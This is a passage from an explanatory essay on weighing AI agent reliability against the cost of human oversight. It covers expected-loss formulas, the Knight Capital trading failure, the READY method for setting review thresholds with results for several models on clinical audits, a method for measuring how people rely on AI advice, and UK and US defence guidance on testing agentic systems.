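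The formula assumes that only failures cause harm, that losses come only from harm, and that automation does not change how often the system fails. If every failed output that is acted on causes harm, the middle factor is the share of failed outputs that are acted on. An organisation can measure this share if it records the failures it catches.

At the depot, planner C fails to send a needed delivery on 2% of nights, and each failure causes a shortage. The formula gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 1 × 100 = 2 a night from these failures. This excludes a further loss of 0.85 a night from the deliveries planner C sends. If a dispatcher who checked the plan each evening could prevent half of these shortages by sending a late delivery, the check would avoid a loss of 1 a night and add 0.05 for the late deliveries. It would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than 0.95 a night.

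Srivastava and Sah include such costs in a total:

$$\text{total cost}(A)=c_{\text{running}}(A)+c_{\text{oversight}}(A)+f\,h(A)\,s.$$

More automation lowers running and oversight costs but raises expected loss. The best level of automation is where a little more would save exactly as much in those costs as it would add in expected loss.

In one worked example with invented figures, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures do harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% do, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off. This result depends heavily on the cost of a harmful failure. If it were less than about $4,800, the reviewers would cost more than they saved.

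### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On August 1, 2012, its automated trading system sent many unintended orders over 45 minutes, which they say cost the firm $440 million. The system was not an AI planning agent, but it acted without waiting for anyone's approval. They put the level of automation at 0.9, use the same figure for the chance that a failure does harm, and estimate the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million. They set $440 million equal to the failure probability × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that the firm's software update had a 98% chance of failing.

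This calculation treats the loss from one disaster as an expected loss, but an expected loss also averages in the updates that went smoothly. If one update in 1,000 led to a disaster of this size, the expected loss would be $440,000 per update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million. With that figure, the same equation gives a probability of 102%.

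Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Both estimates use assumed probabilities. They also fit poorly with the argument that organisations spend too much on preventing failures and too little on oversight, since better testing reduces the loss more.

The SEC's account of the day is better evidence that oversight matters. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. Seven servers processed their orders correctly, but the eighth ran old code that no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

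Knight had several chances to stop the unwanted trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from.

The incident also shows a weakness in treating severity as fixed. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that an agent's mistakes can accumulate before anyone notices, but leave the link between automation and severity to future research. They also suggest that heavy automation may have discouraged Knight from testing its software, in which case automation affected the failure rate too.

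### How much of the work should people review?

Srivastava and Sah left testing their framework to later work. In September 2026, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a method for measuring how much human review an agent needs. Their paper, *READY or Not* (2026), defines reliability as a property of the agent and its human reviewers together. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

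The user first defines what counts as a success and sets a reliability target $Y$. The agent then works through a set of real cases, and the evaluator looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target. In the simplest kind of policy, the agent states its confidence in each finished result. The organisation accepts results with a confidence of at least $\tau$ and sends the rest to a person. Let $c(\tau)$ be the share of results it accepts, $a(\tau)$ the success rate among those, and $a_h$ the success rate of human review. The reliability of the whole is

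$$R(\tau)=c(\tau)\,a(\tau)+(1-c(\tau))\,a_h.$$

If running the agent costs $k_m$ per case and a review costs $k_h$, the cost per case is $k_m+k_h(1-c(\tau))$. The cheapest policy that meets the target is therefore the one with the fewest reviews.

A threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases may have done so by luck and may fall short on the next. Chatrath and colleagues therefore choose the threshold on half of the cases and test it, unchanged, on the other half. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

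The method was tested on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent has to find out whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It looks up the relevant tests in the patient's record, applies a medical standard and gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. These are some of the results for a target of 76%.

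| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Reliability with review | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. About 84% of Sonnet 5's verdicts accepted without review were correct, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

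GLM-5.2 did not qualify because its lower bound was below 76%. Even perfect reviewers could not have changed this, since they would have seen only 10.9% of its verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and none separated its verdicts well enough, so it met the target only by sending every case to a person.

Most of the policies did better than 76% because the researchers required 81% on the first half of the cases, to allow for luck. Over a range of targets, 95% of the policies qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it. Systems that use few confidence levels can also far exceed the target, so the share reviewed at any one target is a rough measure.

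No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, however difficult the case. They calculated that reviewers would have to succeed at least 68% of the time for Sonnet 5's policy to qualify, and 81% for GPT-5.4's. When they repeated the procedure with reviewers who succeed 80% of the time, nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to a person. *Introducing READY* points out that the 90% assumption also limits every policy to at most 90% reliability.

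### What a success target leaves open

A hospital could meet the 76% target and still be worse off than without the agent. Suppose its clinicians could do all the audits themselves, also with 90% success, and that an audit takes them as long as a review. For every 1,000 audits, using Sonnet 5 would save them 704 audits and produce 44 more wrong verdicts. If running the agent costs almost nothing, this is worthwhile only if preventing a wrong verdict is worth less to the hospital than saving 16 audits. With GPT-5.4, the hospital would save 608 audits and get 72 more wrong verdicts, so the limit would be about 8 audits.

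The target also counts every wrong verdict equally, although missing a kidney injury may be much worse than reporting one that did not happen. For work where this matters, Chatrath and colleagues let users define a loss function and add a limit on the loss, such as a maximum CVaR. They did not use such a limit in the clinical study because the worst 1% of its 375 test cases would have been only about four cases. In such a situation, they recommend reporting that the evidence is insufficient rather than relaxing the limit.

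The loss is only a constraint in this method. Among the policies that stay within the limits, the evaluator picks the one with the lowest operating cost, even if a slightly more expensive one would prevent much more harm. To minimise expected loss, the evaluator would add the losses from failures to the operating cost, as Srivastava and Sah do.

### When people follow the wrong advice

Having a person work with an agent does not always help. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An organisation should therefore compare the person alone, the agent alone and the two together.

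If a person and an agent together perform worse than hoped, the fault may lie with the agent's advice or with how the person uses it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to distinguish the two. In its setup, someone must choose between a recommendation from a person and one from an AI system. The *baseline* is the result of always following whichever adviser is better overall. The *benchmark* is the best result anyone could get by choosing case by case, knowing how likely each recommendation is to be right. Any loss that remains at the benchmark comes from the recommendations.

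The rest comes from how people use them. Let $\gamma$ be how often the decision maker follows the AI when the two recommendations differ, and let $r_\gamma$ be the lowest expected loss possible for someone who follows it that often. If $r$ is the actual expected loss and $r_{\text{best}}$ the loss at the benchmark, then

$$r-r_{\text{best}}=\underbrace{(r_\gamma-r_{\text{best}})}_{\text{reliance loss}}+\underbrace{(r-r_\gamma)}_{\text{discrimination loss}}.$$

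Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the depot's dispatcher has a second forecast, as good as planner C's and independent of it. The two forecasts disagree on 194 nights in 1,000, and a manager decides what to do. Using either forecast alone would give an expected loss of 2.85.

| How the manager settles disagreements | Follows the planner | Expected loss | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
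|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a delivery if either recommends it | 50% | 1.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the planner | 100% | 2.85 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 2.85 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Sends a delivery only if both recommend it | 50% | 3.97 | 0 | 2.2 |

The manager who always follows the planner and the one who tosses a coin lose the same amount but need different help. The first should listen to the dispatcher more. The second already follows the planner as often as the best manager does, but has to learn to give more weight to a recommendation to send a delivery than to a recommendation not to. Requiring both advisers to agree is worse than having only one adviser, even though it may sound careful.

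Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, people used AI advice to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the people that always following its advice would have beaten their results in nearly every condition. Even choosing perfectly between the AI's answer and their own would have added little. If the aim is only to label reviews correctly, having people check the AI's answers makes the results worse.

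In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law-school entrance exam, using an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone. Explaining the AI's answers brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because the explanations made people trust the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that the participants did follow the AI too often, but that this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. Explanations that show when the AI tends to fail might therefore help more than general warnings not to trust it.

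The benchmark was calculated from the same data as the participants' results, so it overstates what anyone could achieve. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The method works with any loss function, so it can also show whether people follow the AI when a mistake would be most serious.

### What defence ministries require

Military organisations must decide whether to deploy AI systems whose failures can kill people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set out principles for its AI systems. Its reliability principle, which *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* quotes in full, requires systems to be "suitably reliable" and to "perform as expected, within acceptable performance parameters", but someone still has to decide which parameters are acceptable.

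*Measuring Reliability*, part of a training tool made with the government's defence laboratory, comes closer to expected loss than the rest of the British guidance. It recommends thresholds that balance operational needs against the consequences of failure, so a system for combat may need a much higher standard than one for training. It gives no formula for this balance, but it also advises project teams to consider the worst that could happen. The tool is meant to prompt discussion and does not replace official policy.

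It also holds that an AI system that replaces people or an established method must be at least as reliable as they are. Whether a system meets this standard depends on how one measures reliability. Planner C, as a replacement for planner B, would fail if the depot counted nights without a shortage but pass easily if it counted correct decisions. Comparing expected losses avoids having to choose between these counts.

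The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets out the ministry's binding rules. The ministry judges compliance by how a system does its work, so the rules do not list permitted systems. It expects the most successful systems to deliver the greatest benefit while complying with policy, law and ethical principles. In decision theory terms, compliance is a constraint, so a system that does not comply is ruled out however large its benefit, and benefits are compared only among the systems that comply.

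American guidance concentrates on whether testers can find out enough about a system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input, and because developers often alter the system faster than testers can follow. This makes it hard to decide from particular tests whether to buy or use the system. The guidebook advises testers to join projects early, use mathematical proof alongside physical tests, and check that people trust the system to the right degree. Testers are also expected to describe the system's risks, but the first edition leaves a fuller treatment of risk management and the testing of generative AI to later editions.

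In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and offer commanders options, and promised to test it rigorously. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether such testing is possible. They found eight assumptions behind these practices, all of which are less safe for agents. Two of them are that a system behaves the same way when a test is repeated and that old test results still describe it. But an agent that remembers earlier work may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has changed it.

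They conclude that current evidence cannot support broad claims that such a system is reliable. If some of the methods mature, evidence could support narrower claims, such as how reliable the system is on a limited set of missions or how much its results vary between runs. Human supervision may not fill the gap, because agents that pass work to each other leave less time to catch a failure before it has consequences. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, this would raise the chance that a failure causes harm. Richard and colleagues do not assess how well people can supervise agents, but consider the question a priority for research.

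They separate testing from the decision to field a system, in which an outside authority weighs the test results against operational need, cost and schedule. That authority would also have to weigh how bad the possible failures are. Because some evidence can come only from use, they treat the decision as continuing after the system enters service. They propose setting conditions under which test results expire and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

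The depot could set such a condition for planner C. Planner C stops being better than planner B when about 19% of nights have high demand, or about 15% if planner C also costs 1 a night to run and supervise. In the depot's records, 10% of nights have high demand, so the depot can put planner C into service now, keep counting high-demand nights, and reconsider if their share approaches 15%.
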